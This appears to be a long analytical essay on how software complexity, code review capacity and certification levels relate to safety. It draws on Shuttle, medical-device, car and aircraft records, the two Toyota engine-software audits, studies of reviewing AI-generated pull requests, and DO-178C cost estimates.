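Orr lists seven potentially fatal errors in software that had flown or reached a launch attempt. By his account, the backup would have worked in three of these cases and been useless in one, where the error left the steering jets with no fuel supply. In the other three, whether the backup would have worked depended on factors such as how soon the crew noticed. Up to the mid-1990s, no crew had needed the backup in flight.

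Carmakers do something similar. NASA describes cars that detect when a sophisticated algorithm is misbehaving and switch to a much simpler one that lets the driver limp home. It recommends research into the same approach for spacecraft, where fault protection had concentrated on hardware. NASA's *Considerations for Software Fault Prevention and Tolerance* (2023) also advises designers to plan for software errors in flight as well as trying to prevent them. Where designers do this well, failures in service can fall even as residual defects increase. The failure record therefore reflects the quality of the whole system, and verification is only part of that.

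### Recalls of medical devices and cars

Recalls are the closest thing to a long public record of software failures in medical devices. FDA staff attributed 7.7% of the recalls from 1992 to 1998 to software. *What's Behind Medtech's Recall Epidemic?* (Dix, Ramachandran and Oppenheimer, 2016) gives a figure of nearly 8% for 2010 to 2015. All three are regulatory specialists in the device industry, and a consultancy compiled their data from the FDA's recall database.

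Software recalls rose over two decades from about 35 a year in the FDA's earlier count, which totaled 242, to an average of about 225 a year in the later period. Their share of all recalls stayed about the same because recalls of every kind had multiplied. Within the later period alone, software recalls grew by 111%. Those that the FDA attributed to software design nearly doubled, and those it attributed to poor control of software changes more than tripled. The second increase fits the FDA's earlier finding that most software recalls came from changes made after a product's release.

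These two studies counted recalls differently. FDA staff judged for themselves which recalls were due to software, whereas Dix and colleagues added up the recalls in three of the cause categories that the agency now assigns. Their total would leave out a recall for a software fault that the agency filed under another category, such as general device design.

The share of recalls attributed to software depends heavily on how causes and recalls are counted. *Analysis of Safety-Critical Computer Failures in Medical Devices* (Alemzadeh and colleagues, 2013) examined 5,294 recalls from 2006 to 2011 and attributed almost 23% to computer failures. These included faults in computer hardware, which accounts for some of the difference. The paper also seems to have counted recalls in larger units. Its total comes to about 880 recalls a year, while the figures from Dix and colleagues imply about 2,800,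 probably because the FDA's database can hold several records for one recall that covers several products. The number of recalls attributed to software or computers is similar in both studies, at roughly 200 a year. The three percentages are therefore not good evidence that software's share tripled and then fell back.

The FDA's review of medical device recalls between 2003 and 2012 found that the annual number rose by 97%. According to GMP News' *FDA publishes Medical Device Recall Report*, the agency named software as one of the main causes, alongside device design and faulty materials or components, and thought that tackling all of these might prevent up to 400 recalls a year. The most serious class of recalls also grew, and mainly involved ventilators, infusion pumps and external defibrillators. These devices all depend on software, but the summary doesn't give the number of recalls caused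 by software faults.

These counts aren't adjusted for the number of devices in use. If hospitals had seven times as many devices running software in 2015 as in the mid-1990s, a rise from 35 recalls a year to 225 would mean slightly fewer recalls per device. Manufacturers may also have become more willing to report problems, or the FDA may have become stricter about reporting. I think the recall data are good evidence that software failures in medical devices now make more work for manufacturers and regulators, but poor evidence that a typical device has become more dangerous.

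Car recalls are also harder to interpret because many carmakers can now fix software remotely, and in the United States they still have to file a recall when they correct a safety defect this way. In early 2024 Tesla recalled about 2.2 million cars because the lettering on some warning lights was too small, and fixed it with a remote update. In a count of recalled vehicles, this one recall outweighs a hundred recalls of 20,000 cars each for defective steering.

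Remote updates also make each recall cheaper, since owners don't have to visit a dealer, so a carmaker has less reason to argue that a small problem isn't a safety defect. Recall counts could then rise even as cars get safer. A software remedy doesn't prove that software was at fault, either. Engineers sometimes use new software to compensate for a weak mechanical part, because that costs much less than replacing the part. In the Tesla case, the code presumably drew the letters at the specified size, and the specification was wrong. A useful data series for cars would separate recalls caused by software faults from those where software was only the remedy, and would count injuries as well as vehicles.

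### The aviation record

Airliners have the most reassuring record. In *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, Barnett and Reig Torra (2024) estimated that a passenger's risk of being killed fell 39-fold, from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Meanwhile, the code in Boeing's new airliners grew more than thirtyfold between the 757 and the 787.

The safety record of airliners would probably be worse if unverified complexity had been making them much more dangerous, but most of that record has little to do with software defects. German attributed 70% of aircraft accidents to crew error, and better training, engines and navigation have all saved lives. Software has also prevented accidents, for example by warning pilots that they are about to fly into the ground.

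Software's contribution to the risk can't be more than the total of 1 in 13.7 million, but it could still have grown within that limit. If software accounted for 1% of the risk in the 1970s, or 1 in 35 million boardings, its contribution could have more than doubled since then without contradicting the overall figures.

In its 2007 report on dependable software, the National Research Council warned that the risk of a major catastrophe involving software was increasing because dependability wasn't improving as fast as complexity was growing. The warning covered society's infrastructure in general, but airline passengers' overall risk of death has continued to fall from its 2008–17 level of 1 in 7.9 million boardings, even though the latest period includes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. In those crashes, the flight-control software behaved as its requirements specified, so even a rate of zero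 defects per thousand lines would not have prevented them.

NASA eventually estimated the Shuttle's software risk separately, which is a better approach. Orr reports that its analysts put the overall risk of losing the crew at 1 in 12 for the first flight and 1 in 90 for one of the last. Their estimates for a catastrophic software error during ascent were 1 in 600 and 1 in 4,400. Software made up about 2% of the total risk in both cases, so the risk from software fell about as fast as the risk from everything else. The comparison isn't exact, because the first figure also assumes that the ejection seats failed to save the crew, and later Shuttles had no ejection seats. These estimates also come from a model, since no Shuttle was ever lost to a software error.

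The largest recent software problem in airliners hardly affects the accident statistics. On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down without a command from the pilots. The autopilot stayed on and the aircraft soon recovered, but the crew diverted to Tampa, where at least 15 people went to hospital. Airbus's investigation pointed to one of the computers that control the elevators and ailerons, the surfaces that make an aircraft pitch and roll. On 28 November the company announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls need.

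The European regulator issued an emergency order the same day, requiring airlines to fix each affected aircraft before it could carry passengers again. The order covered about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320-family aircraft in service. On most, engineers only had to reinstall the previous version of the software, which took a few hours, but some older aircraft needed new hardware. Airlines cancelled or delayed flights over the weekend, and by 1 December Airbus had fewer than 100 aircraft left to fix.

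Radiation can flip bits in any computer's memory, so in one sense this was a hardware problem. But going back to the earlier software was enough to make most of the aircraft safe to fly, which suggests that the update had made the computer less able to handle corrupted data. As with many medical recalls, the fault apparently came from a change to a product already in service. The aircraft's code size would not have predicted the problem, because the earlier, safer version must have been about as long as the update.

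## How much code people can review

Engineers can find a defect by running the software or by reading it. Reading can start before the program works, and it can catch mistakes that cause trouble only under rare conditions. But more code takes more time to read, so this part of verification should come under strain early as programs grow.

### Formal inspection

The best-known method of reading code as a team is formal inspection, which IBM developed in the 1970s. Fagan, in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976), recommended a team of four: the designer, the programmer, a tester and a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project. They go through five steps:

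1. **Overview.** The designer explains the design to the team. Fagan considered this unnecessary when the team was inspecting code, having already inspected the design.
2. **Preparation.** Each member studies the code alone, at about 125 lines an hour, with a checklist of the errors that recent inspections found most often.
3. **Inspection.** One member, usually the programmer, talks the others through every piece of logic at about 150 lines an hour. When someone spots an error, the moderator writes it down and the team moves on without trying to fix it.
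4. **Rework.** The programmer fixes the errors, which takes about 16 hours per thousand lines.
5. **Follow-up.** The moderator checks that the programmer has dealt with every error. If the fixes changed more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

Teams find fewer errors after about two hours, so Fagan limited them to two meetings a day of two hours each. At 150 lines an hour, a team can review at most 600 lines a day.

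These speeds are for systems programs, such as operating systems. A team at the insurer Aetna inspected a business program four to six times faster.

Fagan measured inspections by their detection efficiency, the percentage of existing errors that they find. In Aetna's program of 4,439 lines, inspections of the design and the code found 38 errors per thousand lines. The programmers' own tests found another 8, and nobody found any more in acceptance testing or six months of use. The efficiency was therefore 38 out of 46, or about 82%. In a systems programming project, inspections found about two-thirds of the errors reported during development.

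Both figures combine design and code inspections, so reading the code alone must have caught less. They also leave out errors that nobody had found yet. Six months is a short time for those to come to light, because engineers were still finding errors in the Space Shuttle's 1986 software decades later.

### Faster reviews

The largest dataset on a lighter kind of review comes from Cisco. For ten months, 50 developers there checked each other's changes on screen before adding them to a conferencing product. Smart Bear, the company that sold Cisco the review tool, published a summary in CM Crossroads in 2006 that covers 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines of code.

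Smart Bear advised reviewers to read no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and to stop after 60 to 90 minutes. It concluded that a reviewer who goes faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all. Cisco's developers can't have followed this advice consistently, because the average review covered 1,280 lines (3.2 million lines divided by 2,500 reviews). A few very large changes may account for much of that average.

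The evidence for these limits is weak. Reviewers found fewer defects per thousand lines when they read faster or took on more code, but they chose their own speed, and people may read quickly because the code is simple and has few defects. According to mikeconley.ca's summary of the full study, the analysts didn't fully trust the defects logged in the tool, so they went through the discussions from 300 randomly chosen reviews and counted any change that wouldn't have happened without the review as a defect. Nobody knew how many defects the reviewers had missed, so the study can't give a detection efficiency like Fagan's.

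Many of the defects that reviewers find also have little to do with safety. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius classified 759 defects from industrial and student reviews. About 75% had no effect on the software's visible behavior. Fixing them only made the code easier to understand or change, which helps the next reviewer, but a raw count of defects overstates how many failures a review prevents.

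Randomised experiments can separate the effect of a method from the choices of the people using it. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* followed 88 inspections by professional developers and randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers to each team. It also varied whether one or two teams inspected the same code. It reported results that challenged long-held beliefs about the most cost-effective way to inspect, so Fagan's team of four is better treated as a convention than as the best size.

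### Inspecting a million lines

At Fagan's speeds, a team of four inspecting a million lines of code would spend 8,000 hours each on preparation (1,000,000 / 125) and 6,667 hours each in meetings (1,000,000 / 150). That totals about 58,700 reviewer-hours, or 33 years of work for one person at 1,800 hours a year. Rework would add 16,000 hours.

At 600 lines a day, one team would need 1,667 working days, or more than seven years. Finishing within a year would take eight teams.

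By contrast, one reviewer reading at 400 lines an hour, within Smart Bear's limit, would need only 2,500 hours. An organisation could therefore report that it had reviewed all its code after less than a twentieth of the work Fagan's method requires. A claim that people have reviewed code means little unless it includes how many reviewers there were and how fast they read.

Fagan's method is also far too slow for a regulator to repeat. At his inspection rates, the 6.5 million lines of code that IEEE Spectrum reports for the Boeing 787 would take about 380,000 reviewer-hours. FAA staff spent 200,000 hours on the whole aircraft.

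If the team doubles its speed in both preparation and meetings, it saves about 29,300 reviewer-hours. It will presumably find fewer defects, but how many fewer depends on the code and the people. Bell Labs modeled how speed affects the number of defects found, using data from several hundred inspections and later testing, and used the model to set recommended reading speeds (*A Code Inspection Model for Software Quality Management and Prediction*, 1988). A project without its own data has to assume how many more defects it would miss.

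Reviewers might plausibly find the same fraction of the remaining defects in each hour of reading. If they miss a third of the defects in a full-length inspection, they would then miss 58% (the square root of a third) in half the time. More pessimistically, they might find the same number of defects each hour, and so find half as many in half the time.

| Found at normal speed | Found at double speed, same fraction each hour | Found at double speed, same number each hour |
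|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29% | 25% |
| 67% | 42% | 33% |
| 82% | 58% | 41% |

The loss could also be smaller than either column suggests, since 300 lines an hour is still within Smart Bear's limit.

Under the first assumption, if the million lines contain 20,000 defects and the team normally finds two-thirds of them, doubling its speed leaves about 11,500 defects instead of 6,700. The team saves about six hours of reading for each extra defect it misses. In this example, fixing a defect right after inspection takes about 1.2 hours, and Fagan estimated that fixing one late in a project costs 10 to 100 times as much. By those figures, the extra repairs outweigh the reading time saved, even without counting the harm from defects that reach users.

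### Two audits of Toyota's engine software

Toyota's engine software is a rare case in which two outside teams examined largely the same safety-critical code and disagreed. Between 2000 and 2010, American drivers filed thousands of complaints about cars that accelerated on their own, including 3,054 about Toyotas. Toyota recalled millions of cars because the accelerator pedal could stick or get trapped by a floor mat. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, asked NASA to find out whether the electronics could also be responsible.

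NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) lists more than 30 team members, about eight of them software specialists. They concentrated on the 2005 Camry, whose main processor ran more than 280,000 lines of code, not counting comments and blank lines. (The figure of about 460,000 given earlier for the same software uses a broader count.)

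The software study ran from mid-April to mid-August 2010. According to NASA's software appendix, the team worked from 8 am to 7 pm in offices Toyota controlled, because the code couldn't leave them. It sent Toyota more than 100 requests for information, and Toyota flew in specialists from Japan to answer questions.

Inspecting 280,000 lines at Fagan's speeds would take about 16,400 reviewer-hours. Eight specialists working those hours every weekday for four months would have had less than half that time, even if they spent none of it in meetings. NASA instead relied heavily on tools that search code for suspicious patterns, and built models of the functions most likely to open the throttle. NASA found no path through the software that would cause the reported accelerations.

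NASA wrote that no reasonable amount of analysis could prove such a complex system free of errors, and that the lack of proof "does not vindicate the system". Ray LaHood, the transportation secretary, was less careful. The U.S. Department of Transportation quoted him as saying, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas."

In 2013 an Oklahoma jury heard a different account in a case about a fatal crash involving a 2005 Camry. Michael Barr, a software expert for the plaintiffs, had studied Toyota's code with three other engineers. He concluded in his trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, that the code was defective and could cause unintended acceleration. He says his team had about 18 months with the code, while Safety Research & Strategies (2013) reports that his own review took more than 20 months.

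Barr's team also looked at more software. The Ganssle Group's *Toyota's Expensive Software* reports his figure of over a million lines of C. The figure is probably that high because he examined several models built over about eight years.

The teams disagreed partly because Barr's had more time, but NASA also had some of its facts wrong. According to Barr, NASA believed that the main processor's memory could detect and correct flipped bits, but the 2005 Camry's could not. Toyota had also told NASA that the software used at most 41% of its stack, an area of memory for temporary data. Barr's team calculated 94%, not counting the extra stack that functions can use when they call themselves. A stack that overflows can overwrite other data the software needs.

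NASA never received the code for a second chip that monitors the main processor. Toyota didn't have it either, because a supplier had developed it. A Toyota engineer testified that the company hadn't reviewed the design of that software. Barr's team obtained and examined the code. Barr Group's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013) says the team also studied the internals of the operating system and ran parts of the software in a simulator, which NASA had no time to do. NASA had also excluded faults in timing margins from its study.

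The two teams also asked different questions. NASA looked for a fault that could explain the complaints and for physical evidence that it had happened. Barr's team examined what would happen if memory corruption stopped one of the program's 24 tasks. In tests where one particular task stopped, the car could keep accelerating for 30 seconds with no response from the safety features. Barr couldn't say with certainty which defect had caused the Oklahoma crash, but the court only had to decide what was more likely than not.

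The jury found against Toyota and awarded $3 million. Koopman, who had testified for the plaintiffs, reports in *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* (2014) that Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages and still denied that the system was flawed.

The technical argument continued after the verdict. An engineer writing in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) called Barr's explanation of the crash "not credible". He argued that if the task had stopped and the driver had then pressed the brake, the monitor chip would have detected the problem within about 200 milliseconds and closed the throttle to idle. Barr had said at the trial that if the driver already has a foot on the brake, this protection fails until the driver lifts that foot completely. The engineer hadn't seen the source code, and several carmakers hired his company after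 he reviewed the trial materials.

It remains unclear whether software caused the crash, but the errors about the memory and the stack matter even if it didn't. NASA's team was expert and had Toyota's cooperation, yet it wrongly believed the car had a protection that it lacked. An auditor who accepts a developer's description of a system can make this mistake however carefully they read the code. People who audit AI models face the same risk.

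### Reviewing code written by AI

AI systems now write code much faster than people can inspect it. In April 2026 Google's chief executive said that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) compares this with another self-reported figure, from a survey of 1,149 technology professionals by Sonar, a vendor of code-checking tools. Respondents estimated, on average, that AI had generated or significantly assisted with 42% of their code in 2025.

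Inspection at Fagan's speeds takes about 59 reviewer-hours per thousand lines. If a programmer writes 10,000 lines a year, inspecting them takes 590 hours, about a third of one person's working year. If AI helps the same programmer produce 30,000 lines, inspecting them takes a full working year.

Public repositories offer better evidence of what reviewers do. Much of the research uses AIDev, a dataset of pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's software that its maintainers can discuss before merging. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes 932,791 pull requests from AI coding agents, including a more detailed set of 33,596 from 2,807 of the more popular projects. OpenAI's Codex wrote almost two-thirds of the smaller set, so findings from it may not apply to other agents.

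AIDev also has weaknesses as a basis for comparison. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found only 6,618 pull requests by people in the dataset, and had to collect their reviews separately because AIDev didn't include them. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) points out that the dataset doesn't distinguish agents working autonomously from agents that a person has asked for help.

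AI coding agents don't seem to be overwhelming reviewers with unusually large changes. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests changed fewer lines on average than people's, attracted more comments and were merged sooner, though most of these differences were too small to matter much. The number of changes could still be a problem, since many small ones can take more reading than a few large ones.

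More comments don't necessarily mean closer checking, either. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) separates comments that tell an agent what to do next from other human review. A maintainer who gives an agent five instructions may have examined its code less closely than one who asks a colleague one hard question.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agents' changes that maintainers merged without any review fell from over 50% early in its study period to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the 14% for changes written by people. Among projects that merged agents' changes, the share that reviewed none of them fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% by February 2026.

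Maintainers also seemed to choose which changes to check. Among projects that skipped some reviews, 69% of agents' changes to tests were merged without review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. Reviewing tests less often makes sense if faulty tests do less harm than faulty code, but a faulty test can hide a defect in the code.

A record of a review doesn't show that a person read the code. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 11,048 agent pull requests that maintainers had merged or rejected, and 1,249 of them (11%) had no human comments. Maintainers may have read some of those changes without commenting. In every month that *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* covers, the median agent change was also merged faster than the median human one. The agents' changes may have been simpler, or people may have checked them less, and waiting time alone can't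 show which.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reports that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code. This is the company's own figure, and a person can steer an agent without inspecting the code it writes. None of these studies covers safety-critical software specifically, where the rules require much more evidence of checking than a typical public project does.

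### AI as a reviewer

AI can also do some of the reviewing. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code written by other models, and it caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the same kind of code. It also reported bugs that didn't exist. People using the model caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and made fewer false reports.

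Models have improved greatly since 2024, so that result probably understates what AI reviewers can now find. But it comes from answers to users' coding requests, which are much shorter than the control software of a car or an aircraft. To measure an AI reviewer in Fagan's terms, testers would have to plant known defects in a large program, or wait years to learn what the reviewer had missed. They would also have to count false alarms, because people need time to dismiss them.

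Another risk is that similar models used to write and review code could misunderstand a requirement in the same way, so the review would catch fewer errors. Formal proof of AI-written code could replace some of this review, although people would still have to check that the specification is right. Faster review wouldn't have solved NASA's problem with the Camry, since an AI reviewer given the same wrong description of the memory could have made the same mistake.

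## What certification costs and how criticality levels contain it

Inspecting the 787's code at Fagan's speeds would take more than 200 person-years, and inspection is only one part of verification. Certification standards keep verification affordable by grading software according to the harm a failure could do and requiring the most thorough checking only at the top grades. How much this saves depends on how much costs differ between grades. Companies rarely publish those costs, so most available figures come from rules of thumb, vendors and cost models.

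### Levels A to E

Safety engineers start by working out what would happen if each system on the aircraft failed. Each piece of software then gets a criticality level based on the worst failure it could cause or contribute to. *Integrating air transport elicits the need to harmonise software certification* (Kesseler, 2004) gives the DO-178B definitions below. DO-178C kept the same levels, and the last column shows how many objectives DO-178C sets for each.

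| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Loss of the aircraft, or deaths | 1 in a billion | 71 |
| B | Crew can't do their job, or some occupants suffer serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million | 69 |
| C | Crew work less efficiently, or occupants suffer discomfort or injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 62 |
| D | Some inconvenience | No upper limit | 26 |
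| E | None | Not applicable | 0 |

The failure rates apply to whole systems, including the hardware. Nobody can check that a finished program fails less than once in a billion hours, so the standard instead specifies the work developers must do. Kesseler noted a lack of evidence on whether each of the 66 requirements in DO-178B was necessary or effective. The requirements came from a consensus of engineering judgement.

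At level D, developers write plans and requirements, test all the high-level requirements and control changes to the software. Level C more than doubles the number of objectives. According to Hilderman's *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits*, developers must also test the detailed low-level requirements, check the design and code against written standards, and show that their tests run every statement in the program. At level B, the tests must take every branch in the code, and more reviewers must be independent. Level A adds only two objectives, but one is the strictest test-coverage criterion in the standard.

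### Testing each condition

That criterion is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). It matters most where a program combines several true-or-false conditions to make a decision. For each condition, the tests must include a pair of cases showing that changing that condition alone can change the outcome.

Suppose an aircraft's software should open the thrust reversers only if the pilot has pulled the lever and the wheels are either carrying weight or spinning. Four tests are enough for MC/DC:

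| Test | Lever pulled | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Reversers should open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

If the program does nothing when the answer is no, test 1 alone could run every statement. Tests 1 and 2 produce both outcomes, which is enough for level B. Level A needs all four tests. Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the lever, tests 1 and 3 only in the weight, and tests 3 and 4 only in the spinning.

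Now suppose the programmer has read the spin signal backwards, so that the software treats stationary wheels as spinning. Tests 1 and 2 still pass, because the spin signal makes no difference in either. Test 3 fails, because the reversers open while the aircraft is in the air.

Three conditions have only eight combinations, so a tester could try them all. Ten conditions have 1,024, while MC/DC can take as few as 11 tests. But MC/DC can't reveal a condition the programmer forgot, because that condition isn't in the code to be covered. Testers therefore have to write tests from the requirements and use the coverage figures to find what those tests missed.

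### What each level costs

The most detailed public figures come from a study, written around 2009, of the cost of certifying new aircraft radios. Rockwell Collins, an avionics manufacturer, wrote it for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. *What is the Development Effort?*, a guide from the engineering consultancy Solcept, reproduces the main numbers and warns that the study relied on industry averages of unknown origin. The last column of the table below converts these numbers into person-years, at 225 working days a year.

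| Level | Lines of code per person per day | Person-years for 100,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3–12 | 37–148 |
| B | 8–20 | 22–56 |
| C | 15–40 | 11–30 |
| D | 25–64 | 7–18 |

The low rates at level A presumably reflect all the work around the code, such as requirements, tests and certification evidence. With an eight-hour day, a thousand lines take between 670 and 2,700 hours at level A. A full inspection at Fagan's speeds takes 59 hours, less than a tenth of that time. At level D, a thousand lines take 125 to 320 hours, so the same inspection would take about a fifth to a half of the time.

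Hilderman, whose company sells training and consulting on DO-178C, gives much smaller differences between levels. He estimates that level D costs 15% more than ordinary good-quality software, that level C takes 35% more effort than level D, and that levels B and A add little more. His figures are not entirely consistent. He also says that DO-178C raises initial costs by 25% to 40%, but these estimates put level C 55% above ordinary software (1.15 × 1.35).

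The next table shows the effort at each level as a multiple of level D. Rockwell Collins appears twice because its study gives both lines per day and percentage steps between levels, and the two don't agree.

| Source | Level C | Level B | Level A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockwell Collins, lines per day | 1.6–1.7 | 3.1–3.2 | 5.3–8.3 |
| Rockwell Collins, percentage steps | 1.5 | 2.2 | – |
| Hilderman | 1.35 | About 1.5 | Slightly above B |

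The main disagreement is about the top two levels, A and B. Hilderman argues that good tests of the detailed requirements already cover 80% to 90% of the branches, so the stricter coverage rules add little. He also points out that the hundredfold difference in reliability between B and A has to come mostly from redundant hardware. Both arguments are plausible for an experienced team, but the last uncovered branches may be the hardest to reach, and Hilderman has a commercial reason to present certification as affordable.

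Academic estimates don't settle this, because they tend to come from cost models. The best known is COCOMO II, which Barry Boehm and colleagues developed from data on 161 software projects. It adds 26% to the effort when a failure could endanger human life, though users can raise the estimate further through its settings for complexity and documentation. Ganssle's *The Cost of Quality* describes a paper by Benediktsson that estimates effort for the four safety levels of IEC 61508, a general industrial standard. Those estimates also rely on COCOMO, so they are not independent evidence.

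The vendor Solcept quotes a claim by Coverity, which sold code-checking tools, that DO-178 certification typically costs $25 to $100 per line. Solcept's own estimate for levels A and B is 400 to 2,500 hours per thousand lines. This is close to Rockwell Collins's figure but doesn't independently confirm it, because Solcept calculated it from the same lines per day.

Some certification costs have little to do with code. Aviation Week's *What Is The Certification Tipping Point?* reports that certification cost Rockwell Collins more than product development for the first time, partly because of hurdles to approval in several countries. Kesseler illustrates the repetition with Airbus, which over ten years obtained 13 initial type certificates from the European authority, then another 13 from the FAA and 130 from other countries.

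### Cars and medical devices

Carmakers grade hazards from ASIL A to ASIL D, with D the most demanding. The grade depends on how severe the injuries could be, how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily the driver could prevent harm. Solcept quotes an article on ISO 26262 that suggests multiplying the effort for ordinary car software by 1.5 to 3 at ASIL A, 2 to 4 at B, 5 to 8 at C and at least 10 at D. The article offers these figures as examples, not measurements.

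IEC 62304 divides medical software into three classes. Class A can't cause injury, class B could cause a minor injury, and class C could kill or seriously injure someone. Solcept estimates that classes A and B take five times as much effort as ordinary product development and class C seven times. None of the six references it lists is about medical devices, so it seems to have taken these factors from other industries. It also gives ASIL D a factor of seven, although the article it quotes suggests ten or more.

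### Does cost rise exponentially with size?

Grading software by level would matter even more if large programs cost far more per line than small ones. AVSI says development effort "increases exponentially" with lines of code, citing the F-35, which took an estimated 300 times as much effort as the F-16. The GAO says the F-35 took almost 300 times the effort for 177 times the code, and that the 777's software cost more than 28 times as much as the 757's for 21 times the code.

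These figures fit a power law, in which effort is proportional to size raised to a fixed exponent. This is much slower than exponential growth, in which every extra million lines would multiply the effort by the same factor. The exponent is 1.10 for the fighters (ln 300 / ln 177) and 1.09 for the airliners (ln 28 / ln 21). With an exponent of 1.1, doubling the code multiplies the effort by 2.14, so each line takes about 7% more effort. With ten times as much code, each line takes 26% more.

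A power law and an exponential curve can each fit any two aircraft, but a third aircraft can help to choose between them. Virginia Tech's *Cost Considerations* (2024), a set of lecture slides, says the 787 has 42 times as much code as the 757. A power law fitted to the two older Boeings predicts that the 787's software took about twice as much effort as the 777's. An exponential curve predicts at least 33 times as much, which is hard to believe because Boeing finished the 787 and sold it.

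"Exponentially" makes more sense as a description of growth over time. If code size doubles every four years, an exponent of 1.1 means effort doubles about every 3.6 years.

Even the exponent of 1.1 probably doesn't come from recorded costs. COCOMO II calculates effort in person-months as:

effort = 2.94 × (thousands of lines)^E × adjustments for the product, the team and the tools

The exponent E depends on five ratings, including how familiar the problem is and how well the team has worked out the architecture. With average ratings, E is 1.10. Raising the GAO's two size ratios to that power gives 28.5 and 297, which closely match "more than 28" and "almost 300".

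No source states that the ratios came from COCOMO II. But SAVI describes its effort figures for the aircraft as estimates, and *System Architecture Virtual Integration* (Feiler, Wrage and Hansson, 2010) uses COCOMO II for the programme's other cost estimates. The actual costs of four aircraft would also be very unlikely to fall on the model's default curve by chance. If the figures did come from the model, they can't be used to test whether cost rises exponentially, because the model assumes a power law.

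The model is based on real projects, but its estimates can be far off. Math Blog compared an older version's estimates with the recorded effort on 93 NASA projects from 1971 to 1987 and found they were usually within a factor of three. If the F-35's ratio of 300 were off by a factor of three, the true ratio could be from 100 to 900, and the exponent from 0.89 to 1.31. At the low end, larger programs would cost less per line than smaller ones.

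The exponent also depends on how people work. *The ROI of systems engineering* used the COCOMO II database to compare projects that did little to define their architecture and resolve risks with projects that did so thoroughly. After adjustment for other factors, the first group cost 18% more when projects were small and 92% more when they were very large. The model's formula gives these exact figures for 10,000 and 10 million lines, so they reflect a fitted curve more than observations of very large projects. Still, they suggest that careless design gets more expensive as programs grow.

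### The limit of 27 million lines

AVSI's programme also predicted that aircraft software would soon become too expensive to build. Feiler, Hansson and colleagues (2009), in *System Architecture Virtual Integration*, expected aircraft to reach 27 million lines by 2014, at a cost of more than $10 billion. The 2010 paper used COCOMO II to estimate $9.2 billion for the same amount of code, assuming that developers could reuse 70% of it. That is $340 a line, or about $1,130 for each new line if the reused code cost nothing. The paper called a 60-million-line system unaffordable with current methods. Such a system would cost about $22 billion if cost grows with size to the power of 1.1 and reuse stays at 70%.

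The limit is therefore a budget of roughly $10 billion, which the model converts into lines of code. The number of lines changes with productivity. If productivity grew by 4% a year, as Tate assumed, the same budget would buy about 48 million lines in 2026, up from 27 million in 2010, ignoring inflation.

No published count shows an aircraft passing the limit. Estimates for the 787 range from 6.5 million to 14 million lines of code. *A Four Pillar Improvement Strategy to Qualification of Embedded Software Systems* (Feiler, 2018) puts the F-35 at 24 million lines in 2012, but that total probably includes software on the ground. *Why safety-critical software is hitting the "affordability wall"* states that onboard software reached 27 million lines around 2006 and kept growing. Its publisher, TrustInSoft, which sells code-analysis tools, took the date from a 2010 chart of estimated growth. No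 aircraft with a published code size had nearly that much code on board in 2006.

The prediction hasn't failed, but it has barely been tested. Aircraft may have stayed below 27 million lines because more code would cost too much, or because they didn't need it. The example of cars suggests that the number of lines matters less than what they do. At $340 a line, the 100 million lines in a typical new GM car would cost $34 billion. Carmakers can afford so much code because they share it between models and don't develop most of it to avionics standards.

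Feiler and colleagues' 2010 paper also estimated the cost of correcting mistakes. It assumed that this rework makes up half of the development cost, attributed 79% of rework to errors in the requirements, and assumed that better modelling could catch 66% of those errors early. Applying these percentages to a development cost of $9.2 billion gives the paper's headline saving of $2.4 billion. With rework at 30% and a catch rate of 33%, the saving falls to $0.7 billion. The percentages come from published case studies and judgement, and the programme was promoting the modelling method. But if requirements errors cause nearly that much rework, reducing the amount of critical code is only a partial solution.

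### Keeping the critical part small

The best way to reduce the cost of level A software is to write as little of it as possible. The table shows a hypothetical aircraft system with a million lines of code, of which only 5% could cause a catastrophe. It uses the midpoints of Rockwell Collins's daily rates, such as 7.5 lines at level A and 44.5 at level D.

| Level | Lines | Person-years at its own level | Person-years if everything is level A |
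|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 100,000 | 32 | 59 |
| C | 250,000 | 40 | 148 |
| D | 600,000 | 60 | 356 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 162 | 593 |

Dividing the system by level saves almost three-quarters of the work. It would save much less using Hilderman's figures, because level A would cost only about one and a half times as much as level D.

The saving depends on showing that the less critical code can't interfere with the more critical code. If the level C code could corrupt the level A code, developers would have to raise the level C code to level A as well. That would add 108 person-years and bring the total to 269 for the same amount of code.

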